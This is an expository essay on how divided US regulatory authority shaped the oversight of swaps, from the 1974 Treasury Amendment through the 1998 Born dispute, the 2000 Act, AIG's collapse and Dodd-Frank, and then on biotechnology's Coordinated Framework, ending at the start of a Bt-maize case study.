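Suppose a company has borrowed $10 million at an interest rate that follows the market. Fearing a rise, it agrees to pay a swap dealer a fixed 6 per cent a year on $10 million for five years, and to receive the market rate on the same sum. If the market rate is 7 per cent, the dealer pays the company the difference, $100,000 for the year, which offsets the higher interest on the loan. If the rate is 5 per cent, the company pays the dealer $100,000. The $10 million in the swap, which traders call the notional value, is used only to calculate the payments and is never exchanged.

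Surveys by ISDA, the swap dealers' trade association, give the notional value of interest-rate and currency swaps, and of interest-rate options from 1988, that were outstanding at the end of each year:

| Year | Notional value (trillions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 0.9 |
| 1990 | 3.5 |
| 1993 | 8.5 |
| 1995 | 17.7 |
| 1997 | 29.0 |

The total rose more than thirtyfold in ten years. Some of the increase came from adding options to the survey, but options made up only about a sixth of the 1997 figure.

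Notional value shows how fast the business grew, but it greatly overstates the money at risk. Suppose that, soon after the company signs, the fixed rate on new five-year swaps rises to 7 per cent. The company's contract now saves it $100,000 a year compared with a new one. Those savings are worth about $410,000 today, or 4 per cent of the notional value, and the company would lose roughly that much if the dealer failed.

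GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1996) reports a similar ratio from a March 1995 central bank survey of a wider range of privately agreed derivatives. The contracts had a notional value of $47.5 trillion. Replacing them at the prices of the time would have cost about $2.2 trillion, or 4.6 per cent of the notional value. Even the smaller figure was large enough to matter to the banking system.

### Four ways of staying out

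The first decision to leave such markets alone predates swaps. When Congress was writing the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction into law in 1974, Treasury officials worried that it would cover the markets in foreign currency and government bonds, where banks already traded futures-like contracts with each other. According to Jickling's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (2003), Treasury saw no need for a new regulator because small investors did not take part in these markets, which seemed to work well with little oversight.

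Congress agreed and passed the Treasury Amendment, which excluded transactions in foreign currency, government securities and several other instruments from the CFTC's statute unless they were futures traded on "a board of trade", meaning an organised exchange. The amendment did not mention swaps, which hardly existed yet. Payments under an ordinary interest-rate swap depend on an interest rate and involve no sale of a government bond, so dealers could not be sure the exclusion covered it.

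If a swap counted as a future, only the CFTC could regulate it, and the law required it to trade on an exchange that the agency supervised. Dealers traded swaps privately, so a court that classified the contracts as futures might have declared them illegal and unenforceable. Jickling writes that the CFTC "made no move to assert its jurisdiction" as the market developed in the 1980s. He notes that the main dealers were large banks and securities firms, while the businesses registered with the CFTC were futures brokers.

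The agency may also have stayed silent because it was safer. Until 1992 it had no general power to exempt a future from the exchange-trading rule, so declaring that swaps were futures could have thrown the whole market into doubt. Acting could therefore have done much more harm than the volunteer's dilemma usually assumes.

Bank regulators had clearer authority. Bowsher (1994), then head of GAO, the congressional audit office, told a House subcommittee in *Financial Derivatives* that these regulators could supervise all the financial activities of banks and their holding companies. In the 1980s they largely tolerated the swap business, and Jickling suggests they may have welcomed the income because many banks had done badly in commercial and foreign lending.

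Securities firms tended to place their swap business in affiliates, separate companies under the same owner, over which the SEC had very little authority. Insurance companies also dealt in swaps through affiliates, over which state regulators had limited power and federal agencies had none. For these affiliates, the gap in oversight was largely due to a lack of legal authority, unless the CFTC was prepared to treat swaps as futures.

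The less regulated dealers were growing faster. According to Bowsher, the derivatives business of insurance firms grew by 100 per cent from 1990 to 1992 and that of securities firms by 77 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for banks. Banks, which were the most closely supervised, were therefore losing market share. This does not prove that dealers were trying to escape regulation, since the figures include derivatives traded on exchanges and the smaller businesses may have grown faster partly because they started from a smaller base.

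Bowsher was more concerned about the links between dealers. Fifteen large firms handled much of the American business in privately agreed derivatives, and they traded heavily with one another. One firm's failure could endanger the others, including banks whose deposits the government insured. Bank regulators had issued guidelines on managing these risks, but nobody could make all 15 follow them. Bowsher asked Congress to put the affiliates under one or more federal regulators, and argued that a "patchwork quilt of federal and state agencies" no longer suited industries that had become interconnected.

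This is the mismatch of boundaries that Buzbee describes. A bank regulator could have made its own banks safer, but they would still have been exposed to dealers it did not regulate. The volunteer's dilemma, in which one willing agency is enough, understates the problem here.

### The exemptions of 1989 and 1993

The CFTC took its first formal step in July 1989, when it issued a policy statement creating a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which it would not regulate a swap. A later CFTC notice in the Federal Register (1998) lists the conditions. The parties had to tailor the terms individually and enter the swap in connection with their business, and they could not market it to the general public. They also could not use exchange-style methods of closing out contracts or a clearing house, the body that guarantees trades on an exchange. The statement reassured dealers about the agency's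 intentions, but a court could still decide that a swap was an illegal future.

Congress responded in 1992 by letting the CFTC exempt contracts between "appropriate persons" from most of the Commodity Exchange Act, including the exchange-trading rule, if the exemption served the public interest. The agency used that power in January 1993 and made the exemption retroactive to October 1974, when its exclusive jurisdiction became law. *Exemption of Swap Agreements* (2002), in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers any swap that "may be subject to the Act", so the CFTC could protect swaps without deciding whether they were futures.

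A swap had to meet four conditions:

1. **Eligible parties.** Both sides had to be on a list that included banks, insurers, governments, companies with more than $10 million in assets and individuals with the same. Smaller companies could qualify if they had a net worth of $1 million and used the swap in their business.
2. **No standardised contracts.** The swap could not belong to a class of interchangeable contracts with the same main economic terms.
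3. **Credit had to matter.** Each party had to have reason to consider whether the other could pay.
4. **No exchange.** The parties could not trade the swap on a facility where many participants dealt with one another.

The CFTC kept its powers against fraud and price manipulation. The agency explained in the Federal Register that the last three conditions were meant partly to prevent the growth of an unregulated market that worked like an exchange. They marked the point at which private deals between large firms would start to need the rules that applied to futures.

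Jickling judged that by 2000 the financial swap market met only the condition on eligible parties. Many swaps had become standardised and interchangeable, and firms traded them over short periods like other financial instruments. Businesses had set up or proposed swap exchanges and clearing houses. A clearing house takes the opposite side of every trade, so the original parties no longer need to worry about each other's credit.

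Jickling's evidence is stronger on standardisation than on the other two conditions, since a proposed clearing house does not change the contracts that firms have already signed. The exemption also applied to each swap separately, and many may still have qualified. But the CFTC recognised that its conditions no longer matched the market, and in June it proposed to drop the ban on standardised contracts, and to drop the credit condition for swaps that went through a clearing house (CFTC, 2000).

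The CFTC was thus preparing to change the limits of its oversight, which it had set seven years earlier. The change might have been sensible, because a clearing house can make a market safer and the old conditions discouraged dealers from using one. Before the end of the year, Congress passed a statute that removed most of the swap market from the CFTC's authority.

### Neglect or a considered judgement?

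Another possible explanation for this record is that regulators considered swaps and concluded that professionals could look after themselves. The lack of regulation would then be a deliberate choice, like FDA's decision not to regulate glowing aquarium fish, rather than the neglect that Buzbee's theory describes.

A good deal of evidence suggests that officials did not simply assume someone else was watching. Treasury officials gave reasons for their position in 1974. The CFTC set out detailed conditions twice, and it used the asset thresholds in its 1993 rule as a sign of financial sophistication. When GAO wanted Congress to give some agency authority over the securities firms' affiliates, SEC officials testified in June 1994 that their existing powers were enough. GAO's *Securities Firms* records that the SEC and the CFTC had worked with six large dealers on a voluntary system of oversight.

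Bank regulators also paid attention to derivatives in the 1990s. GAO found that by late 1996 they were collecting more information on banks' derivatives and had issued rules requiring banks to hold capital against market losses. But the same review found that the affiliates' dealing was still growing and "largely unregulated".

A general faith in professional markets does not easily explain that contrast. Bank and non-bank dealers sold similar contracts to similar customers, so officials who thought those customers needed no protection had little reason to treat the dealers differently. Oversight was strongest where an agency was clearly responsible for the whole firm, as Buzbee's theory would predict. But bank regulators also had another reason to be careful, because the government insures bank deposits and would have to cover some of the losses.

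The belief that swap users were professionals also needed re-examining after 1993. Any government body could qualify for the exemption, whatever its size or experience. In December 1994 Orange County in California filed for bankruptcy after losing an estimated $1.7 billion on its treasurer's heavily leveraged investments. GAO classed this among losses on derivatives and related products, so it is not direct evidence about swaps, but auditors reported that the county's supervisors had failed to do their job. A county supervised that way was hardly the expert user the exemption was meant for.

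Several kinds of evidence would help to separate neglect from judgement:

- **Internal records.** Memos from the 1980s that weighed the danger of a dealer's failure would support the idea of a considered judgement. Memos that treated swaps as another agency's business would support Buzbee.
- **Responses to new facts.** Officials acting on a belief about professional users should have reviewed it when less expert users arrived. Officials relying on one another would have had no particular reason to.
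- **Countries with a single regulator.** If one agency supervised every dealer in a country and still left swaps alone, divided authority could not be the main cause there.
- **Reactions to a volunteer.** In the volunteer's dilemma, the other agencies are glad when one of them acts. If they object, they disagree about whether anyone should.

Agencies probably left swaps alone at first because of what they believed, and divided authority helps explain why no one was responsible for checking whether that belief still held as the market changed. The CFTC volunteered to check in May 1998, when it asked for public comment on its exemptions, but the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC publicly opposed it.

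## Conflict between agencies and the choice of a weak regulator: derivatives from 1998 to 2008

In April 1998 Brooksley Born, the chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), asked the government's other financial regulators whether anyone was watching privately agreed derivatives closely enough. They opposed her so firmly that by the end of 2000 Congress had removed most swaps from the CFTC's jurisdiction. In 2008 the government rescued American International Group (AIG), an insurer that was running out of cash to back the swaps it had sold on American mortgage debt. The federal agency responsible for supervising AIG as a whole was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which mainly supervised savings banks.

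### The dispute of 1998

Born raised the matter in the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which consists of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. Handwritten notes of the meeting later surfaced in President Clinton's library. *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes the notes at length but warns that nobody knows who took them or how closely they follow the speakers' words.

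According to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said that the financial community was "petrified" of CFTC oversight. He cited "uncertainty over trillions of dollars of transactions" and said that if Born asked for public comment, the Treasury would announce that the CFTC had no jurisdiction. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, feared that dealers would move their business to London. Arthur Levitt of the SEC thought it "problematic" for the CFTC to go ahead without the other agencies. Born thought Rubin was asking the CFTC not to uphold the law. Rubin claimed that he did not object to the substance of what she was doing, but said there was a "better way to proceed".

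Born went ahead anyway, and on 7 May the CFTC issued a concept release, which asks for comments before an agency proposes any rule. The release, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), explained that the market had kept growing since the exemptions of 1993, that less experienced users had entered it, and that firms were proposing central trading and clearing systems. GAO had counted 360 substantial losses among users of derivatives, though some of the losses known by then involved products outside the CFTC's statute.

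The CFTC's questions covered most of what a regulator might do. It asked which contracts and customers should qualify for an exemption, and whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, keep records or report their trades. It also asked whether the industry could police itself or another agency could do the job. The CFTC wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and would consider loosening its rules as well as tightening them. It promised that any new restriction would apply only to later contracts, and that dealers could keep relying on the existing exemptions in the meantime.

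Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt replied the same day in the *Joint Statement by Treasury Secretary Robert E. Rubin, Federal Reserve Board Chairman* (1998), expressing "grave concerns" about the release. They questioned the scope of the CFTC's jurisdiction, worried about reports that its action might increase legal uncertainty, and said they were prepared to pursue legislation.

### Why a question could threaten existing contracts

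The claim that a request for comments endangered trillions of dollars of contracts had some basis, because the request revived the old risk that a court would treat a privately agreed swap as an illegal off-exchange future. Anyone who had lost money on a swap would have a reason to make that argument.

The 1993 exemption protected only swaps that met its conditions, and the growing number of standardised swaps might not meet them. The CFTC also could not waive the section of its statute that divided securities products between itself and the SEC, and that section banned some kinds of futures on securities. A dealer who had promised a customer the return on one company's shares therefore could not be sure that any exemption would protect the contract.

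These weaknesses all predated Born's release, and the release did not change which swaps qualified for the exemption. But it hinted that the CFTC thought it could regulate swaps, which suggested that some of them might be futures. A lawyer for the losing side of a swap could have quoted it in court. Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt also did little to calm matters when they told every dealer in the country that the regulators disagreed about who had power over swaps.

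Their fear justified a narrower remedy than the one they chose. Congress could have declared that swaps between large firms would stay valid even if they broke the exchange-trading rule, while still letting an agency require capital or reports. Sarah Rosen, a White House economic adviser, questioned the Treasury's case in an internal email at the time. By the Treasury's reasoning, she wrote, "we could never discuss possible regulation of any market". She added that without a better justification, the Treasury sounded as if it wanted to protect traders from regulation.

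### The draft bills, Long-Term Capital Management and the moratorium

By June, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC had drafted a bill to stop the CFTC from making any rules until after the 2000 fiscal year, according to a White House budget analyst's email obtained by the Project On Government Oversight. The Working Group would study the market in the meantime. In July the House banking committee held a hearing on a bill to restrain the CFTC, although the agriculture committees oversee that agency. Born (1998) objected in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* that the bill would prevent her agency from acting even in a market emergency. Six days later she told the Senate agriculture committee that she also had significant concerns about the Treasury's draft.

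Greenspan told the House committee that banking and securities regulators already checked the soundness of swap dealers, and that beyond this there was no need to regulate contracts that professionals negotiated in private. GAO's findings on the affiliates of securities firms and insurers had shown that he was at least partly wrong about the dealers.

Two months later, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly defaulted. Drawing on the later official inquiry into the financial crisis, Born (2011) writes in *Deregulation* that the fund held derivatives with a notional value of $1.25 trillion on less than $5 billion of capital. Notional value exaggerates the money at stake, but with more than $250 of contracts for every dollar of capital, the fund had little room for error. Officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York judged that a default would endanger the financial system,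 so they persuaded 14 of the firms on the other side of the fund's contracts to put up $3.6 billion.

The fund's customers and trading partners were about as professional as any in the market, so the episode was evidence against the view that professionals needed no outside supervision. Congress still imposed a six-month moratorium on the CFTC in October 1998. The law's sponsors said the Working Group needed time to study derivatives and hedge funds.

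### What the 2000 Act took from regulators

Born left office in June 1999. The change of chairman ended the CFTC's disagreement with the other three agencies in the Working Group, though it did not change the market that had worried Born. In the group's November report, all four agencies recommended that Congress exclude swaps between large or expert parties from the CFTC's statute, since anything else would "perpetuate legal uncertainty or impose unnecessary regulatory burdens". Jickling notes that disagreement among federal regulators had previously made it hard for Congress to settle the question.

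Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000. It did more than confirm the old exemptions, because an agency can revise its own exemption but not a statute. The parties it covered were much like those of 1993. For privately negotiated contracts between them, the Act had these effects:

- The CFTC lost jurisdiction over swaps on financial prices and rates. It kept limited powers over energy and metals contracts, mainly against fraud and manipulation.
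- The SEC could still pursue fraud in swaps based on securities, but could not write rules to prevent it or require the contracts to be registered.
- States could no longer apply their laws against gambling and "bucket shops", businesses that take bets on market prices without buying or selling anything.

Bank regulators could still examine banks that dealt in swaps, but a dealer that was not a bank had no comparable supervisor unless another part of its business made it subject to one.

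The limits on state law mattered most for credit default swaps. In a credit default swap, the buyer pays a regular premium and the seller pays out if a borrower defaults or a debt security fails. This works like insurance if the buyer owns the debt, but otherwise it is closer to a bet that someone else will go bankrupt. States regulate insurance, and state gambling laws might have allowed a court to void the bets.

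Congress dealt with gambling law expressly, but insurance law is less straightforward. An insurance policy compensates its holder for a loss, while a credit default swap pays whether or not the buyer has lost anything, so sellers could argue that swaps had never been insurance. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009 to find the causes of the crisis, went further and said that the 2000 legislation barred state insurance supervisors from regulating the swaps. According to its conclusions on AIG, which Insurance Journal printed in full, those supervisors would otherwise have required AIG to hold adequate reserves and stopped it from selling protection to speculators or signing contracts that obliged it to hand over collateral.

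### What AIG sold

AIG was an insurance group with about $1 trillion of assets and operations in 130 countries. Its derivatives business, AIG Financial Products, traded largely from London under managers in Connecticut. The parent company guaranteed all the unit's contracts, so customers treated them as obligations of AIG, which had the highest credit rating until 2005.

The contracts that brought the company down covered complex securities built out of mortgages and other debts. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how they worked:

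1. A bank owns the safest slice of a pool of mortgage securities, worth $100 million, and pays Financial Products $100,000 a year for protection.
2. Investors in the riskier slices absorb the first losses, so Financial Products owes nothing unless the losses are severe enough to use up their stake.
3. The contract also says that if the market price of the safe slice falls, Financial Products must hand over cash as security.
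4. House prices drop, nervous investors sell, and the slice now fetches $70 million. The bank can ask for up to $30 million at once, even though no loss has reached its slice.

In actual contracts, the amount also depended on AIG's own credit rating, so a downgrade led to further demands. Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, still maintained after the crisis that he had not expected any real economic losses. "We insured only the super-senior tranche," Cassano (2010) told the commission, referring to the safest slice. Swap dealers usually avoided the word "insured." Cassano may have been right that ultimate losses would be small, but AIG needed the cash long before anyone could find out.

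The commission put the mortgage-related swaps at $79 billion. If the 30 per cent fall in the example applied to all of them, demands could reach $24 billion. AIG had about $9 billion in cash in the second week of September 2008, according to *September 2008*, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's chapter on the bailout. The group held far more in its insurance companies, but state supervisors restricted how much the parent could take from them.

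Gensler (2010), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, said that these swaps were part of a credit book with a notional value of $527 billion in 2007. More than 70 per cent of the book was protection that banks, mostly European ones, bought to satisfy their own regulators. Under international capital rules, a bank with protection from AIG could treat a risky loan as if AIG owed the money, and so hold less capital. Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, described this as renting another institution's credit rating. These contracts did not cause AIG's losses, but they made European banking supervisors dependent on the health of a company that none of them supervised as a whole.

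### How a savings bank determined AIG's supervisor

In 1999 the OTS granted AIG a charter for a federal savings bank, which opened the next year. Any company that owned a savings bank became a "savings and loan holding company", and the OTS had power to examine it and its subsidiaries. If AIG had bought a commercial bank instead, the Federal Reserve would have supervised the group. The savings bank had assets of $1.1 billion, only about 0.1 per cent of the group's, according to *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (Finn, 2010), testimony by a regional director of the OTS.

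Finn argued that the law gave the OTS this power mainly to protect savings banks from their owners. Financial Products never did business with AIG's savings bank, so its swaps did not obviously threaten the bank's depositors. On this view, the OTS was responsible for checking whether AIG might harm its savings bank, and nobody had asked it to assess the risk to the financial system.

That description of the statute's purpose is fair, but it leaves out a commitment the OTS had sought. The European Union required foreign financial groups doing business in Europe to have the equivalent of a consolidated supervisor at home, meaning an agency that oversees the whole group. OTS officials lobbied for their agency to be accepted as that supervisor for AIG and promised "continuous on-site reviews" of the company and its subsidiaries. Europe's coordinating supervisor recognised the OTS's supervision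 as equivalent in January 2007. Finn pointed out that this gave the agency no extra legal power. It did, however, give European authorities a reason to believe that a US agency was overseeing the whole group.

A lack of power was not the main obstacle either. Under a 1999 law, the OTS had to rely where possible on state supervisors for information about insurance companies. Financial Products was not an insurance company and had no specialist regulator of its own, so the OTS had nobody to defer to. OTS examiners did examine the unit, though they complained that Cassano gave them little cooperation.

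The examiner in charge told the commission that for some years his team had not known about the credit default swaps, although AIG gave the total in its annual reports. In July 2007, a week before the investment bank Goldman Sachs first demanded collateral, the agency concluded from a limited review that the risk was too small to measure. John Reich, the agency's former director, said that even in September 2008 he had "no clue" how large the liability was. He also said that Financial Products had slipped through a regulatory gap and that he had never been sure what authority he had over it.

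| Regulator | Responsibility at AIG | What its officials could see |
|---|---|---|
| State insurance supervisors, led by New York and Pennsylvania | The American insurance companies | The insurers' accounts and investments, but not Financial Products' contracts |
| OTS | The savings bank, and the group that owned it | In principle the whole group; in practice very little about the swaps until 2007 |
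| SEC | AIG's reports to its shareholders | The total of the swaps, as AIG disclosed it |
| CFTC | None after the 2000 Act | Nothing beyond what was public |
| European bank supervisors | Banks that bought AIG's protection | Each bank's own contracts |
| Federal Reserve Bank of New York | None before the rescue | From August 2008, a serious shortage of cash |

That summer, New York Fed officials were considering emergency loans to more kinds of company, and set up a team to study AIG. When they met the OTS in August, OTS staff said they were "generally comfortable" with AIG's access to cash. A New York Fed analyst disagreed and listed six reasons for concern, including the collateral demands and the risk of a downgrade. A colleague soon called AIG's position "precarious". Finn emphasised that the OTS had also become more critical and had lowered AIG's rating in March. Even so, the New York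 Fed understood the danger better than the OTS did that August, although it was not responsible for AIG.

On 15 September the rating agencies downgraded AIG, which triggered demands for billions of dollars in further collateral. The next day the New York Fed lent it $85 billion, and the government took a stake of about 80 per cent. Authorised federal support eventually reached $182.3 billion (GAO, *Financial Crisis*, 2011).

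### Did AIG choose a weak regulator?

The commission's majority accused AIG of regulatory arbitrage, saying that it had set up a large business in an unregulated product, run much of it from London, and chosen a weak federal regulator. AIG did all three, but the timing makes it harder to show that they were parts of one plan. Financial Products had been trading since well before the OTS arrived, and by Finn's account it wrote most of the credit default swaps between 2003 and 2005. AIG applied for a savings bank in 1999, before it had signed those contracts, so it is very unlikely to have applied in order to hide them.

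Whether or not AIG chose the OTS to avoid a stricter regulator, the arrangement suited both sides. The OTS depended on fees from the firms it supervised, so its officials had a reason to attract large companies and keep them. AIG had a home supervisor that satisfied European regulators and asked few questions about swaps.

Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, argue that such arbitrage was possible because bank regulators' powers overlapped too little. Many people had concluded after 2008 that it came from having too many regulators with overlapping powers. A firm can escape a strict agency by choosing a lenient one only if the choice ends the strict agency's power over it. On this argument, Congress should have considered giving bank regulators more overlap.

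AIG fits the argument quite well. The Federal Reserve had no authority over the group before the rescue, and the disagreement of August 2008 suggests that a second supervisor would have noticed things the OTS missed. But by then AIG was visibly short of cash and house prices had been falling for two years. It is much less certain that the Federal Reserve would have objected in 2004, when the swaps were profitable and the securities behind them had top ratings. Two supervisors with the same powers might also have left the work to each other, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Overlap would have stopped AIG from avoiding a strict regulator only if at least one of the regulators had wanted to be strict.

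### Would regulation have prevented the crisis?

The commission's majority found that "sweeping deregulation" of these derivatives had made AIG's failure possible, and called the 2000 Act a key turning point on the way to the crisis. They cited the market's growth from a notional $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008. Born was one of the commissioners, so the report's account of 1998 is partly a judgement on her own dispute.

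Six of the ten commissioners endorsed the report, and the other four dissented. The dissenting views run to 126 pages, according to a notice from the government's library programme (FDLP, *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report*, 2011). Three of the dissenters, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, argued that American deregulation could not be the main explanation because housing bubbles and bank failures had also occurred in countries with quite different rules. They put more weight on a worldwide supply of cheap credit. In a separate dissent, Peter Wallison blamed federal housing policy for encouraging risky mortgages.

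Mahoney (2018) argues in *Deregulation and the Subprime Crisis* that Congress only codified the status quo in the 2000 Act. Swaps had already been legal and largely unregulated for years. He traces the panic mainly to investors who had made short-term loans against mortgage securities and then rushed to get their cash back. He thinks a power to ban privately traded derivatives would probably not have prevented the crisis or made it much milder.

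Mahoney is right that the Act lifted few restrictions that were in force. It did remove the power to impose new ones, as he acknowledges, so its effect depends on what regulators would have done with that power. After Born left the CFTC, its new chairman joined the Working Group's recommendation to exclude swaps, and in June 2000 the agency proposed to relax its own conditions. Even without the Act, the CFTC might well have imposed no new restrictions before 2008.

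The commission's argument is stronger for AIG itself, because holding reserves or posting collateral from the start would have made it far more expensive for AIG to sell so much protection. But the swaps were only part of AIG's trouble. Its insurance companies also lent out their securities in return for cash, which they had to repay or roll over every two weeks on average, and invested much of the cash in longer-term mortgage securities. The portfolio reached $90 billion. When borrowers wanted their cash back, AIG could not sell the securities for what it had paid.

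Peirce, in *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG*, argues from this history that AIG needed better risk management, not another regulator. State supervisors had approved the agreements under which the insurers' money was invested, and they began pressing AIG to reduce the risk before the crisis, though not soon enough. This weakens the commission's suggestion that insurance law would have kept AIG safe. Regulating the swaps might still have helped, because swaps and securities lending drained cash from the same company at the same time, and AIG might have survived either alone.

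### Divided authority or faith in markets?

Regulators might have left swaps alone because their authority was divided or because they believed that markets policed themselves. If division was the main cause, officials with undivided power should have behaved differently. A 1994 law let the Federal Reserve set rules against abusive mortgages for every lender in the country, and no other agency was blocking it. Born notes that the Fed still refused to act effectively, even though its staff knew lending standards were falling. Its general counsel later explained, "The mind-set was there should be no regulation."

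Evidence from other countries also suggests that a single regulator is not necessarily a strict one. Gensler told the commission that he knew of no major country that had directly regulated these markets in nearly 30 years. Britain settled the legal status of derivatives in 1986, when Parliament made them enforceable and left most oversight to the industry (Lockwood 2020, *From bombs to boons*). In 2001 Britain put most financial supervision under a single authority, and the London swap market continued to grow.

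Lockwood's own explanation is that American officials changed their minds about risk. In the early 1990s many of them worried that derivatives could spread a crisis from one firm to another. By the end of the decade they saw the contracts mainly as a way to move risk to whoever could best bear it. She relies on public speeches and reports, and accepts that these may not show what officials thought privately. The belief was certainly public, though. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission recounts that in the early 2000s the director of the OTS posed for an annual report with John Reich, then vice chairman of another bank regulator and later head of the OTS. They were using a chainsaw and pruning shears to cut the "red tape" around a stack of regulations.

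Industry pressure also played a part, though its influence is hard to separate from that of officials' own beliefs. Rubin told the commission that he had not opposed regulating derivatives, but that resistance from financial firms had been insurmountable. His account is consistent with the notes of April 1998, in which he objected to Born's method more than her aim, but it also served his interests as a former Treasury secretary speaking after the crash.

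Belief and pressure together seem to explain the 2000 Act better than divided authority does. One agency offered to act and three tried to stop it, so this was not a volunteer's dilemma. Divided authority even gave the sceptics their only official voice. If Greenspan had run a single financial regulator in 1998, there would probably have been no concept release. But divided authority also made Born's challenge easy to defeat, because her opponents could dispute her jurisdiction without having to show that swaps were safe.

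Divided supervision explains more of what went wrong at AIG. It put an agency focused on a $1.1 billion bank, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), in charge of supervising a trillion-dollar group, and let several other authorities assume that the rest was under control. A stricter OTS director might have overcome this, because the agency had the power to examine AIG Financial Products. But a supervisor with a broader mission would have had less excuse for thinking that the unit's swaps were someone else's responsibility.

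### What Congress changed in 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 changed the rules for derivatives more thoroughly than it changed the division of authority among regulators. For the first time, it required swap dealers to hold capital and collateral against their positions, whether or not they were banks. It also required most standardised swaps between financial firms to go through clearing houses, and dealers to report their trades.

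Congress abolished the OTS and divided its work among three existing agencies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency began supervising federal savings banks, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation state-chartered ones, and the Federal Reserve the companies that owned them. Consumer protection in finance, which seven agencies had shared, went mostly to a new bureau. A new council of regulators could place large financial companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision if their failure might threaten the financial system.

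The SEC and the CFTC remained separate and split the swap market between them, several agencies still supervised banks, and states still regulated insurance. Camacho and Glicksman argue that Congress, trying to reduce duplication, required coordination so weak that clearer divisions of responsibility might have worked better. They also argue that because Congress blamed overlap for regulatory arbitrage, it never seriously considered adding more overlap.

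The change from the old regulatory structure to the new one left a gap in the supervision of AIG itself. *AIG Remains in TARP*, a July 2012 report by SIGTARP, the inspector general for the bailout programme, warned that the company's non-insurance financial business had been without a consolidated banking regulator for more than two years. The council placed AIG under Federal Reserve supervision in 2013 and released it from that supervision in 2017.

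## Biotechnology: old laws applied product by product

American officials disagreed for two decades about whether swaps needed regulation, but they agreed early on that genetic engineering did, and they chose to regulate it under existing laws. By the early 1980s companies were asking to test engineered organisms outdoors, and no single federal policy covered such tests. The White House set up a working group of agencies in 1984. Two years later it published the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), which still determines how the agencies divide the field.

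### A framework without a statute

The Coordinated Framework is a policy statement that gave no agency new powers. The working group preferred existing health and safety laws because they could protect the public sooner than new legislation and would give companies more certainty. Engineered products had so many uses, each with its own regulator, that officials did not see how one statute could cover them all. They also did not want to hold back what they called an infant industry.

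Jurisdiction therefore depended on a product's intended use, as it did for products made by older methods. FDA regulated food and drugs. EPA regulated pesticides and, under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, many other engineered microbes. USDA regulated plants, plant pests and animal vaccines, and continued to inspect meat. Research funding agencies and the worker safety agency had smaller roles.

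Microbes meant for release outdoors were the hardest products to place, because their use alone did not settle the matter. Officials sorted the engineered ones that were not pesticides roughly as follows:

1. If a microbe combined genes from different genera (groups of related species), EPA reviewed it.
2. If the genes came from a single genus but one source could cause disease, USDA reviewed agricultural uses and EPA reviewed the rest.
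3. If the genes came from a single genus and no source caused disease, EPA asked only for a report.

USDA could also become involved in EPA's cases if the microbe might be a plant pest. When two agencies had a role, the framework's charts usually marked one as the lead.

This sorting required agencies to agree on what counted as a new organism or a pathogen. The Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee, a group of senior officials, wrote definitions, and each agency then adapted them to its own statute. The agencies also promised reviews "of comparable rigor". But "release into the environment" still meant slightly different things at different agencies, and Hoffmann notes that the definitions stayed controversial because organisms outside them could escape review. Fogelman, in an early legal critique, complained of overlaps and gaps, and pointed out that nobody had designed the statutes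 for biotechnology.

When EPA proposed rules for engineered microbes under the toxic chemicals law, other agencies on the committee objected and asked the White House budget office to block the rules. The committee had no statutory authority to settle the dispute and had stopped functioning by 1989, according to *A call for congressional action* (2025), a policy brief whose authors include staff of the biotechnology company Novonesis.

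The White House updated the framework in 1992 and 2017. The 1992 update restated the framework's principles and called for oversight only where a risk was unreasonable. The 2017 update listed which office handled each kind of product and described the agencies' agreements with one another. Neither update changed the division of authority among the agencies.

### Regulating the product or the process

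Under the framework, agencies were meant to judge a product by its characteristics and use, regardless of how it was made. Rules that apply on that basis have a product-based trigger, while rules that apply because of the technique used to make the product have a process-based trigger. American policy has favoured product-based triggers since 1986, but agencies had to find their triggers in statutes that didn't mention genes, and two of the three ended up with triggers that were partly process-based.

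USDA had authority over plant pests, and most crops are not pests, so the department based its regulation of engineered crops on where their new DNA came from. A plant became a "regulated article" if the engineer had used genetic material from an organism on a list of plant pests. Engineers often did, because a plant virus is a convenient source of the DNA that switches a gene on, and a soil bacterium that infects plants is good at carrying genes into them. A plant with the same trait made without such material did not meet this test, although USDA could still regulate it if officials had reason to think it posed a pest risk.

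FDA treats the altered DNA in an engineered animal as a drug, so its trigger also depends on technique. A farmer who breeds cattle conventionally for the same trait needs no drug approval. EPA's trigger is closer to the framework's ideal, since a substance that plants produce to kill insects acts as a pesticide. EPA regulates that substance and the DNA needed to make it, but not the plant.

Even when intended use determines which agency regulates a product, physically identical products can fall under different agencies. *Wolbachia* is a bacterium that researchers put into mosquitoes, and it can reduce their numbers or make them worse at carrying viruses. *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines*, a European review of rules for modified insects, explains that American officials treat the bacterium as a pesticide if the developer claims the first effect and as an animal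 drug if the developer claims the second. A developer can therefore choose a regulator by choosing which effect to claim. FDA's guidance on mosquito products invites anyone who intends both effects to contact FDA, the pesticide regulator, or both.

### One maize plant, three reviews

Monsanto's maize MON810 contains a modified gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). The gene makes the plant produce a protein that poisons certain caterpillars, including the European corn borer. The White House's *Case Study No. II Bt-Maize* describes how the agencies reviewed the plant.

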